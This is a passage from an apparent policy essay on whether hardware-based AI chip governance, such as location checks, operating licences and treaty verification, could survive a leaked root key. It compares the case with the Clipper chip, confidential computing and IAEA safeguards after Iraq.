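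Large companies continued to build on attestation after it was forged on one kind of processor. Google announced a new cloud service for private AI processing in November 2025, soon after the researchers published their findings. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence, which uses attestation on its newer chips, generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

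Two differences make this case less reassuring for chip governance. The researchers took secrets from individual processors, and each secret exposed far fewer machines than a root key would. The vendors could also say that they had never promised to stop an attacker who held the hardware. A regulator could not use that defense after a leak, because under a chip regime the owner holds the hardware and may be the person the rules are meant to stop.

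### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors concentrated on nuclear material at the sites Iraq declared, and for years they reported no diversion. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that inspectors had been visiting regularly.

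The discovery was a serious embarrassment, but governments gave the inspectors more powers instead of dismissing inspections as worthless. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites. The agency also began testing dust from buildings for traces of nuclear material and making more use of information from governments. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely.

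In 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must tell the agency about much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'. More than 140 countries have since brought such an agreement into force.

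The reforms had limits. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a country that wants to hide something can decline it. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Still, the agency had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, whereas earlier inspections in Iraq had missed uranium enrichment there.

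The nuclear inspection system survived the discovery that Iraq had cheated, but that is weaker evidence that chip governance would survive a leaked key. Iraq evaded inspectors by working where they did not look, but the inspectors' seals and measurements still worked in Japan and Germany. A leaked root key would cast doubt on the same verification tool in every country at once.

### What separated collapse from repair

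| | Clipper chip | Confidential computing | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | Private calls that police could decrypt | Protection from the computer's operator, with physical attacks excluded | Assurance about declared nuclear material |
| Who the failure harmed | Police, since users could evade them | Customers who relied on unknown operators | States that might have faced an Iraqi bomb |
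| Available substitute | Other encryption without government access | Few that ran as fast | None that most states would accept |
| How people found out | A researcher published the flaw | Researchers warned vendors, then published | Inspectors found the programme after a war |
| Powerful users who still needed it | Mainly the US government | Cloud and AI companies | The United States, Russia and many other states |
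| Outcome | Collapse | Continued use, with extra checks | Wider inspection powers after six years |

All three failures became public and only Clipper collapsed, so disclosure does not explain the difference. Disclosure still matters to a regime's survival, because if a regulator had known about a theft for two years and said nothing, owners would have good reason to doubt its next assurance, including any about a new key.

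The availability of substitutes and the interests of powerful users better explain which systems survived a failure. Clipper competed with encryption that protected users equally well without giving the government access, and only the government wanted the access mechanism, which was the part that failed. Cloud companies needed confidential computing to win customers. Nuclear powers did not want more countries to have the bomb, so they improved the inspections.

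Whether the promise helps or hurts depends on who is expected to attack the system. A modest promise is easier to keep, but it has to cover the people the system exists to control. Three cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, and they leave out systems that failed so quietly that nobody wrote about them.

### Location checks

Location checks would probably survive a leak, though more of them would be on-site audits. Supporters have promised only that the checks would raise smugglers' costs, and the June draft of the Chip Security Act already allows audits in place of location signals. The Commerce Department would still need to know where exported chips were. Nvidia would also have a reason to keep some form of tracking, because Congress might otherwise prefer to ban more sales.

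The checks also burden honest owners less than a shut-off does. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia limited its tool to monitoring to head off concerns about kill switches. An attacker who took over the tracking service might learn where a company keeps its chips, which could be serious for a military customer but would not stop the machines.

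The public might not make these distinctions. China's regulator mentioned tracking and remote shut-down together, and the Act's first version also encouraged people to connect them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required location checks within 180 days, followed by a study of further mechanisms, such as slowing chips down, which officials could then have made mandatory within two years. The June draft does not require a kill switch, which makes tracking easier to defend after a leak. If Congress added that requirement later, a leak could discredit both.

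A regulator could make hardware-based governance more likely to survive a leak by describing location checks from the start as one source of evidence among several. An official who had told Congress that tracking would end smuggling would have a much harder time defending the program afterward.

### Operating licences

Licensing resembles Clipper most closely. It would burden every owner to control a few, and after a leak those few could escape control. Evaders would also have a better substitute, since a chip without a licence check does everything a governed chip does. The government would want the system to continue, but the cloud companies paying for it would have little reason to defend it.

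Licensing would also be expected to do the most, which is to disable smuggled chips wherever they are, and inspections could not restore that ability after a leak. If someone then used the key to shut down a hospital's computers, legislators might abandon the policy, even if the attack would have worked without any licensing law.

The regulator would first have to stop licensing from harming the people who comply with it if licensing is to survive. It could suspend the licence requirement for cooperative owners of the affected chip generation and rely on inspections instead. It would also need governed chips that did not depend on the leaked key, either from another vendor or with an independent root, to show that licensing could still work.

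Recovering from a leak would be easier if the licence check were in network equipment, which Foster's planned bill might allow, because the operator could replace the equipment's key without replacing the chips. The law would restrict less, since a chip could still run alone, but one leak would also undermine it less.

### Treaty verification

Members of a treaty are most likely to repair it if they still fear an unrestrained race more than each other's cheating. They could not buy a substitute from another supplier. After a public leak they would also share the problem, and each could propose inspections without accusing the others.

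The Iraqi precedent would be hard to repeat between equals, because the Security Council imposed searches on a country that had just lost a war, and nobody could impose them on the United States or China. A side that no longer wanted the treaty would more likely refuse, as North Korea did. If one member had stolen the key, the other would learn of a deliberate violation and have to wonder what else it had missed.

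Inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors did. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and individual countries took longer to accept it, but a secret training run could finish within months. The treaty would need to include the wider inspection powers from the start and let either side invoke them within days if it loses confidence in the key.
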